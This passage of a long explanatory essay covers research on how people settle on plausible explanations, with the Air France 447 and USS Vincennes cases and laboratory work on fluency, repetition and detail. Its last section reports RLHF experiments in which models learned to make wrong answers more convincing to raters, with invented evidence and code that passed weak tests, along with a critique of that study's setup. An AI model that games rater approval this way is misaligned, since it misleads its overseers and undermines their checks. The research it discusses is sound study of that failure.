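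People begin to question a frame when a fact does not fit it. The governor, for example, had supported the new government, and had no record of drug trafficking and no known ties to America's enemies in the previous ten years. People can then preserve the frame, as Marta did, or compare it with a rival, or replace it and reinterpret the old facts. If they have lost one frame and have no other, they have to search for a new one, as the smokejumpers did with minutes to live.

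The major thought the governor might not realize how the meetings looked, but a second report pushed him toward the hostile explanation. In August, a junior officer asked the governor, who indicated that he was talking to every group in the region. The major's organization gave this little weight because the officer was so junior. Later that month, the major and a senior leader met the governor. The senior leader concluded that the governor was building bridges between factions, and the major accepted this, although he had heard much the same explanation weeks earlier from someone with less authority. Sieck and colleagues treat the bridge-building explanation as the truth, but their source is the major's own recollection, and he may only have exchanged one plausible account for another.

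People seem to rarely compare one frame, or account of a situation, with another. In one experiment, 11 officers read reports from a peacekeeping mission and explained aloud what was going on. About 60% of their remarks elaborated a frame and about a third questioned one, while only 2% of the novices' remarks and 5% of the experts' compared frames. None of the officers pointed out a specific anomaly.

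A second experiment gave 60 people the governor's case without its ending. Among officers with field experience, 77% questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45% of laypeople. This seems to count against the idea that people settle for the first plausible account, but the researchers had asked everyone what else they would want to know, and nobody asks a crew on a hillside that. Despite questioning the evidence more often, the experienced officers were more confident than laypeople that they understood the situation (71% against 53% on average, before they explained it).

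In *Understanding “Influence”*, Pontis and Blandford wrote that the data/frame model had not been extensively tested, and they tried it on 11 researchers who were working out how a scientific community was structured. A more serious problem is that the model is compatible with almost any outcome. It includes both defending a frame and abandoning it as responses to an anomaly, but doesn't predict which one a person will choose.

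### When a story feels good enough

Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues propose in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023) that a person explains a surprise by building a story, a chain of states that leads up to it. She links the states using causes she already knows, then tests each link by imagining it. A link seems plausible if one state flows easily into the next. If the causes she knows of are not enough to produce the next state, she feels a strain.

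Marta's story starts with an aging battery, followed by a cold night, a weak current, a slow engine and finally a click. She can imagine every step. The meter reading creates a gap in the story. Under the model, she can close it by gathering more information, finding fault with the reading, making an assumption or adding to the story. She makes an assumption about old batteries and finds this assumption plausible.

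Each new anomaly needs another repair. If the total effort becomes too great, people lose faith in the story and look for a different one, or become more open to one they had dismissed. If the effort stays low, they stop. This stopping rule is the model's main addition to Weick. Matuschak, in *Klein et al*, a set of reading notes on a 2007 chapter about the data/frame model, describes a stricter rule in which sensemaking ends when no important fact is left unexplained. In the newer model it ends when the story feels sufficient. Some such rule is unavoidable, because every explanation can be taken further and nobody can follow one all the way down. (Psychologists have found that people tend to stop at a shallow level, which they call the illusion of explanatory depth.)

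An older theory, by Connell and Keane, ties plausibility to how well a scenario fits what a person already knows. "The bottle fell off the shelf and smashed" is plausible because people have seen similar things happen, while "the bottle fell off the shelf and melted" is less plausible because it requires a very hot floor. Klein and colleagues argue that the effort of imagining a step matters more than how many versions a person can think of. They also predict that people stop abruptly, when the pieces fit together, rather than gradually. The 2023 paper does not test this prediction, though an experiment could.

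The model comes from 23 cases, which Klein selected from an earlier collection of 73 because they had richer detail and seemed to have more reliable sources. Both sets were convenience samples from books, newspapers, magazines and social media. Klein read each case, tried to imagine himself as the person in it, and generalized from what he found. He was the only reviewer, so no one checked whether another reader would arrive at the same model from the same cases. The cases used to illustrate the model are also the ones it came from.

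### Air France 447

The paper's most detailed example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, along with the software that normally prevents stalls. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. As Klein and colleagues tell it, the junior pilot apparently believed that the plane could not stall, so he kept climbing. The stall warning confused him. It then stopped because the plane was flying so slowly, and he must have felt relieved.

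In the model's terms, his story was that a protected plane climbs safely. The warning opened a gap in that story, and the silence seemed to close it.

The BEA, the French air accident agency, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. Its final report confirms that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the junior pilot may have shared a common belief that the plane could not stall, but it also gives reasons to think he believed the plane was flying too fast. He may have taken the shaking and the noise of the air for signs of high speed. He said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

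Either belief fits the model, since both would let him dismiss the warning. But another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the long stall warning, and the investigators could not rule out that the pilots never identified the stall warning. That possibility would not fit the model, because a warning the pilots did not notice could not have caused them any strain.

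The pilots also may not have had an account of what was happening by the end. When the captain returned from his rest, his colleagues told him that they had lost control, did not understand what was happening and had tried everything. According to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator said that the two co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall. Their confusion is more like the last minutes at Mann Gulch than like reliance on a comfortable explanation.

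Klein and colleagues write that the more experienced co-pilot seems to have taken over and lowered the nose, which brought the warning back. However, the recorders show that he took control for only a moment before the junior pilot took it back. About 40 seconds later, the junior pilot lowered the nose himself. This was the right kind of correction, but the alarm returned as the plane's speed readings became valid again. Weick expected action to show people where their account was wrong. In this case, the alarm was silent when the nose was raised and sounded when it was lowered, which misled the pilots about which correction was right.

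The published example is therefore simpler than the record. It gives each pilot a clear belief and role, whereas the investigators list several possibilities for almost every decision. Klein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that others have explained the pilot's behavior differently, for instance by poor training. FlightGlobal described the official summary of causes as discursive, and attributed this partly to the impossibility of being certain about the human factors.

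On earlier flights, crews had dismissed stall warnings and nothing had gone wrong. The BEA studied previous cases in which airliners lost their speed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard the stall warning had considered it surprising and irrelevant. At Air France alone, captains filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of them mentioned a stall warning. None of those flights crashed. In the autumn of 2008 the airline judged that the problem did not immediately affect safety, but its engineers kept pressing for better sensors, and the first batch arrived six days before the accident.

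An accident study would normally include only the flight that crashed. In a study of Flight 447 alone, dismissing the warning would seem to be a fatal habit. The other flights suggest that crews usually did so without harm, which may be why the habit persisted. Nobody knows how often it has helped pilots by letting them ignore a false alarm and attend to something more urgent.

### The USS Vincennes

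Klein and colleagues also use the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* put the dead at 290. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft approached. The captain, Will Rogers, considered two stories, that it was an airliner on its normal route or that it was a military plane preparing to attack. Some of what he had heard fit neither. In Klein's analysis, Rogers tried to explain away the details that didn't fit each story, found that this took more effort for the airliner story, and rejected that one.

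His crew had told him that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, and it had not answered repeated radio warnings. A passenger jet would have little reason to descend toward a warship without responding.

But the aircraft was climbing. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the mistake to a mix-up over the track numbers the ship's computer assigned to aircraft. Rogers asked about track 4474, and the answer he got described a different plane. The pilot's failure to respond also had an innocent explanation. U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* reports that he could have thought all but one of the warnings were for someone else. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, sent the one clear warning 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired. The airliner was also broadcasting a civilian identification code.

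Rogers may have compared the two stories sensibly and reached the wrong answer because his facts were wrong. He also kept looking, but the update he asked for misled him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* gives a more psychological explanation of the bad information, that nervous operators misread their screens. That would be a good example of a frame determining what people see, since men who expect an attack may see a descent. But if the bad information came from a mix-up over numbers, no psychological explanation is needed.

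David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, correctly concluded that the same aircraft was an airliner. He saw it climbing steadily, detected no sign of a fighter's electronics, and got no reaction when he aimed his missile radar at it. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than his. The smokejumpers had made a similar mistake when they took other men's calm as a sign that those men knew something.

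Rogers's decision to fire is also weak evidence of what he believed. If he waited and was wrong, his own crew might die, so he could have fired even if he thought the two stories equally plausible. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he felt he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. By that account, Rogers was treating the aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise. The official findings quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* excused him on the similar ground that he could hardly protect his ship and clear up every ambiguity in the time he had. The military was judging one of its own officers, but the point about time is hard to dispute. Klein's explanation, that the airliner story took more explaining away, may still be right, but nobody measured how much explaining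 away each story took, and fear of waiting too long would have led to the same order.

### What the stopping rule implies for fluent text

The people in these cases had fragments of information, alarms and a few minutes, and none of them was reading a polished explanation. The closest of Klein's 23 cases to a chatbot's answer is probably a *New Yorker* article by Malcolm Gladwell, because a skilled writer had already made the connections for the reader. The article was about the Branch Davidians, the religious group whose standoff with federal agents at Waco, Texas, ended in tragedy in 1993. Klein and colleagues write that the group's behavior seemed completely irrational at the start of the article but made a lot of sense by the end.

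If Klein and colleagues' model of how people construct explanations is right, a fluent AI answer could make readers stop searching early. Readers keep looking while they notice a gap between one step and the next, and a fluent answer fills the gaps before they notice them. It may also remove the strain that would later have made them doubt the whole story. This is an inference from the model, which Klein and colleagues did not test on machine-written text.

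An experiment could test this inference with three versions of the same wrong diagnosis. One would leave out a doubtful link, another would state it in a smooth sentence, and the third would state it in a clumsy one. Each participant would read one version and could ask for more evidence before deciding. If the inference is right, those who read the smooth sentence should ask for the least. Comparing them with those given no link would show the effect of filling the gap, and comparing them with those given the clumsy sentence would show how much of that effect comes from fluency.

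The result could also be the opposite, because readers can question a link when it is written out. The Kosovo scenario never stated that the students decided for themselves whether to ride the bus, and hardly any of the laypeople thought to ask. If a chatbot had stated this, even fluently, more of them might have noticed that it was only an assumption.

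## Laboratory experiments on what makes an account seem true

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested what makes a statement seem true by changing one feature, keeping the rest the same and seeing whether people believe it more. They have varied ease of reading, repetition, detail and scientific jargon. Accident investigators cannot make this kind of comparison, because they cannot rerun a crash to see what the pilots would have done with a less convincing story. If people stop searching once a story feels good enough, as Klein and colleagues propose, these experiments help explain what produces that feeling.

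### Ease of reading and repetition

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in red or blue, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

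The effect was very small, about 0.13 standard deviations. With bell-shaped data, a score picked at random from the easy condition would be higher than one from the hard condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Reber and Schwarz nevertheless drew the broad conclusion that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process can affect whether people think it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists other sources of ease, including legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent.

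A chatbot's answers are all equally legible, so these experiments do not test the polish and confident tone that matter most with AI. Good organization is part of that polish, and it is more relevant to truth than text color is. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief.

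Psychologists have studied repetition much more than legibility. In the classic 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the truth of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the participants judged another set that mixed old statements with new ones. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, participants gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether true or false. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

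*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of this effect. A statement's rating rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second time people saw it, and repeated statements scored 0.50 standard deviations above new ones. But 23 of the studies had not reported standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues estimated them from the others. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, set out to update the analysis but gave up because they thought too many papers left out the necessary numbers.

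Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, went ahead with a meta-analysis of 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, or about 60% in the random pairing. They too had to fill in missing numbers, but the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 under their lowest and highest assumptions. Repetition therefore has a real but modest effect, which varies considerably from study to study.

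Participants in these experiments mostly judge one-line trivia statements on subjects they are unlikely to know about. They lose nothing by being wrong, and they cannot look anything up, whereas Marta could have asked a mechanic. The low stakes may matter less than they seem to, since Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate. They also cite experiments in which it persisted when people already knew the relevant fact. But repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. A shift of this size could sway someone who is undecided about a battery, but would hardly persuade her of something absurd.

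Ye and colleagues describe a second explanation, which would change what the experiments imply for AI. On this view, repetition strengthens the connections between ideas in memory, and a statement seems true when the ideas it brings to mind fit together. Polished wording alone would therefore have little effect. A chatbot would be more persuasive when it repeated an explanation the user had already seen, or connected its explanation to things she knew.

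### Detail and coherence

Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more plausible while making it less likely to be true. The best-known demonstration uses a description of Linda, an invented woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

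The reason it cannot be right is that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If T stands for bank teller and F for feminist, then

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T) ≤ P(T),

because P(F given T) is at most 1. Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description, that 20 of them are bank tellers, and that 15 of those 20 are active feminists. The probability of "bank teller" is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the probability of "feminist bank teller" is 1.5%. If all 20 were feminists the two would be equal, but the second could never be higher. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge how well a description matches Linda and report that as its probability. When they left out the personality sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

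The same thing happened when the extra detail supplied a cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47% on average. If the second group was right, the chance of a suspension for any reason was at least 0.47%, more than three times the first group's estimate. The invasion gave the second group a way to imagine the suspension happening.

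Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought this kind of test was closer to everyday life, where nothing prompts people to compare a story with a less detailed version. A chatbot user is usually in the same position, reading a single explanation with its causes filled in. Each added cause makes the explanation seem more plausible, which hides the fact that it also makes the whole explanation less likely to be right. If an explanation has five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole explanation has only a 59% chance of being right (0.9⁵).

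Experts did not do much better when they relied on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short cases, such as one about a woman with a blood clot in her lung after gallbladder surgery, and asked them to rank each patient's possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked a combination such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone. Shortness of breath is typical of a clot, while partial paralysis is very unusual.

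However, the wording of the question made a large difference. The heart attack questions in the table asked about men in a health survey, and the error was to think that the men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack outnumbered all the men who had had one.

| Form of the question | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
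| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Linda: the same, with "bank teller" reworded to add "whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda: pick a statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |
| Heart attacks: estimate percentages | 147 undergraduates | 65% |
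| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 undergraduates | 25% |
| Heart attacks: the same, after first estimating how many men are over 55 | 360 undergraduates | 11% |

Critics of the experiment, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued that many participants were not reasoning badly. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean something close to "plausible". A participant who has just read a paragraph about Linda's politics may reasonably assume that the experimenter wants her to use it. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, after accepting the rule, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The drop from 65% to 25% when people counted men instead of estimating percentages fits this criticism, because a request for a count is hard to misread.

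Misunderstanding of the question cannot fully explain why people judge a more detailed account to be more probable. Of the 62 physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman asked how they had understood the question, 60 had read it as intended. Another test avoided the word "probable" and asked people to choose a sequence of die rolls that would win them $25 if it came up. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra roll at the front, so it could never be the better bet. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence because it looked more typical of the die, and 62% of those who only imagined the bet also chose it.

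Even if the critics are right about Linda, the result matters for Weick's argument, because it would mean that people who hear "probable" often answer a question about plausibility instead, and that the two answers differ. It would not show that people act on the plausible answer when something depends on it. Tversky and Kahneman also chose problems that would produce the error, and they warned that their figures do not show how common it is in general.

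They also partly defended it. A more specific statement is less likely to be true but often more useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though the second is more likely to be right. Marta would have learned little from a chatbot that said only that something electrical had failed. Specific details can also be evidence that the speaker knows something. A mechanic who mentions green crust on the ground cable has probably looked at it. The same detail is weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot, which can produce it without anyone having looked at the cable.

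### Jurors and the best story

The statements about Linda are only a sentence long, but jurors have to decide what happened from days of testimony, usually heard out of order. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986), people drawn from jury pools each reached a verdict on the same case. Pennington and Hastie proposed that jurors first arrange the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it best. The Open University's *Jury decision making* describes this "story model" as the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

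In 1988, Pennington and Hastie tested whether the order of evidence affects verdicts. Mock jurors received the same evidence in a murder case, but each side's evidence came either in the order of the events or in the order in which witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of jurors voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defense's did. Because the evidence was the same, the difference must have come from how easily jurors could turn it into a story. In a later experiment, they again found that this ease affected verdicts, although it did not improve jurors' memory of the evidence.

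When both sides presented their evidence in story order, 59% voted guilty, close to the 63% when neither did. Story order had a large effect only when just one side used it. A trial is designed to prevent that imbalance by giving each side a lawyer and a chance to answer the other, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis generally gets only one side.

In the later experiments, jurors who judged once, at the end of the case, behaved as the story model predicts, but those who gave a new judgment after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running total. People may therefore rely less on a finished story if they have to make judgments along the way, which is hard to do when a chatbot's answer arrives complete. All these jurors decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with people who may have built different stories.

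### Satisfaction with weak explanations

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), movie plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one possible cause is people confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works.

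Researchers have reproduced the drop in ratings, but its cause is less clear. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people lower their ratings because they run into specific gaps in what they know. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2022), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered studies that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings for unrelated things. For example, after struggling to explain how a zipper works, people become less sure that they know how snow forms. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

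A popular extension of the idea has replicated less well. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy worked. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a paper with three failed attempts to reproduce this result. It also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues in 2023, in which positions became more extreme. People can apparently learn that they understand less than they thought without changing what they believe.

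That limits what the illusion implies for fluent AI text. A person who reads an explanation does not have to produce one, so she may not notice how little she understands. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers from AI and other outside sources become easier to get. This is plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood zippers, not whether they accepted false claims about them.

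In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant information could make a bad explanation seem better. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation for this tendency was that people have trouble switching their point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

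On a scale from −3 to 3, the 81 participants without training rated the bad explanations −0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Their ratings of the good explanations barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90. The 22 neuroscience students also rated bad explanations higher when the neuroscience was included. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

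*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results. In an online study of 430 people, adding neuroscience to explanations raised ratings among less expert participants, and this effect weakened as expertise increased, much as Weisberg and colleagues had found. But it did not raise the ratings of bad explanations significantly more than those of good ones. The researchers also had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of a single finding in class between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. The students rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83) than with it (0.28), and rated the bad one near zero either way. Some of the 18 findings in the online study drew much higher ratings than others, so a result based on one of them may not generalize.

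A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 people and found a mild but reliable effect. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were with an explanation, or how well they understood it, than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict as a juror. This seriously qualifies the argument about AI, because readers may be satisfied with an explanation without being convinced by it.

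Brain images seem to have even less effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on a well-known finding that a brain image makes the text beside it more credible. When they failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and concluded that the image has little or no effect.

There is better evidence that length makes explanations more satisfying than they deserve to be. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 322 people judged explanations of psychological findings and found the longer ones more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other studies in which people preferred explanations that listed more causes, or that gave the phenomenon a label without explaining it. A chatbot can supply length, causes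 and labels on any subject. But extra length, unlike jargon about the frontal lobe, often adds information, so readers will often be right to prefer a longer explanation.

### When ease is a useful cue

The habits in these experiments look foolish partly because the experimenters removed whatever usually makes them work. Reber and Schwarz, for example, chose each sentence's color without regard to its truth. Outside the laboratory, ease and truth can go together. When they do, a person who trusts what feels easy will often be right without checking.

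Repetition is the clearest example of a cue that makes a claim seem true. If people make independent mistakes about the height of Mount Everest, they will give many different wrong figures, so the figure a person hears repeatedly will usually be the right one. The cue fails when people share a mistake, as they might if they had all asked the same chatbot.

Polish can also be informative because a human author who explains something clearly has often taken the trouble to understand it. Suppose a reader comes across 100 true explanations and 100 false ones, and that 60 of the true ones are well written but only 30 of the false ones. If she believes only the well-written explanations, she will be right about 60 of the 90, or 67%, compared with 50% if she chose at random. If a language model had instead written up all 200 well, the same rule would make her right only half the time, because good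 writing would no longer be evidence that an author had made the effort to understand the subject.

A more accurate model could restore much of what she lost. If a chatbot gives 1,000 fluent answers and 950 are right, a user who believes them all will be right 95% of the time. Fluency can even remain a good guide to which source to use. If she also reads 1,000 clumsy forum posts, of which 700 are right, she will do better to trust the polished text. But in this example, fluency cannot help her find the chatbot's 50 mistakes, because they are as well written as the right answers. As models improve, she will see fewer mistakes, but she will also have less experience with them and less reason to look for them.

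Readers might learn to ignore polish once it stops indicating accuracy. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease of processing with falsehood, and they then tended to judge easily processed statements false rather than true. The effect was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than from color contrast. People can therefore unlearn the cue, at least for short statements in an experiment that teaches them the new pattern. A chatbot user doesn't get this training without feedback on which answers are true, and if the chatbot is usually right, she will learn to trust it.

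## Training experiments: do models learn to convince rather than to be right?

The detail, coherence and ease of reading that make an account seem true can also sway the people who rate a model's answers during RLHF. Several experiments have tested whether training on these people's ratings makes a model's mistakes more convincing.

### How approval and correctness come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is whether an answer is right, as judged by experts with unlimited time. The human rating is whether a person with limited time thinks it is right. The proxy is the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model. Developers want correct answers and can afford to collect some human ratings, but they train the model on the proxy.

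In an invented example, graders pass 95% of correct answers, and the proxy's verdicts always match theirs. Model A is right more often than Model B, but Model B's wrong answers are more convincing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong answers that pass a quick check | 40% | 70% |
| Approval after a quick check | 57 + 16 = 73% | 52 + 32 = 84% |
| Wrong answers that pass a careful check | 10% | 15% |
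| Approval after a careful check | 57 + 4 = 61% | 52 + 7 = 59% |

Training on the quick verdicts favors Model B, and training on the careful ones favors Model A. If c is the share of answers that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, then

approval = 0.95c + f(1 − c).

One more percentage point of accuracy therefore adds 0.95 − f points of approval, while a one-point increase in f adds 1 − c. For Model B, one more point of accuracy adds 0.25 points under a quick check and 0.80 under a careful one, while a one-point increase in f adds 0.45 under either. So the more easily mistakes pass, the less a model gains by being right. The formula also implies that the problem is worst on tasks that a model often fails. If a model is right 95% of the time, a one-point increase in f adds only 0.05 points of approval.

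A proxy can also fail obviously. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizer that scored well on an automatic metric with summaries people could barely read. Developers notice such failures when they look at a few examples. The argument about plausibility concerns a worse case, in which text raises the proxy score and people don't notice its flaws.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues looked for this case using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in its set. The sets averaged 34 tests.

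The researchers first trained two small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, to imitate human answers. They then trained the models further on one of three proxies for human judgment. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the graders in a pilot study, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

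The final graders were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. The Upwork graders had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

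Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed.

| Proxy used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

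In the first setting, the graders ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the rise in accepted wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed does not explain it. The graders had not become lazy either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

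The graders' comments suggest that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable, including statistics that one grader cited as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read, so graders relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and a grader could easily find the error.

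### The failed replication and the reply

Researchers often cited this experiment as proof that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on its code and found two serious faults in the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* First, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the originals, they estimated that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward models scored each argument without access to the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

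A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better, and a reward model that doesn't have the story cannot penalize invented evidence. In the formula, the setup held c at about 50%, so training could improve only f.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known. They then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. This time the score rose again, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

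To find out which change mattered, they put both faults back but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the two faults entirely explain the original pattern. The older model, or one of the smaller changes, must have contributed.

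The original authors replied that both features were realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long passage either, and judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the full story. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may still have to do so. They accepted that people could disagree about which effects count as intended, but maintained that this one was unintended.

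The reply is a reasonable defense of the setup as a model of hurried raters, but a less convincing defense of the original paper, which presented the setup as standard practice and did not discuss the cuts. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so readers could not have spotted the problem there. The debate judges also had other help, such as quotations that software had checked against the story.

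Chandna and colleagues measured correctness and the proxy, but neither side has shown the corrected model's answers to human graders, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes are more or less convincing than before. Even if they are just as convincing, a more accurate model would mislead people less often. If people accept 70% of a model's wrong answers, about the rate Wen and colleagues found, a model that is right half the time would mislead them on 35% of questions, and one that is right 72% of the time would mislead them on about 20%.

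Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings either, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days. They argue that the first reading setting has the same faults. The programming setting has milder ones, since the software cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code that is harder to read. They did not expect these faults to explain most of the programming result, so it is the strongest part of the original evidence. But that result rests on ten graders and one small model, and the rise in the graders' error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

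### Graders who see only part of the situation

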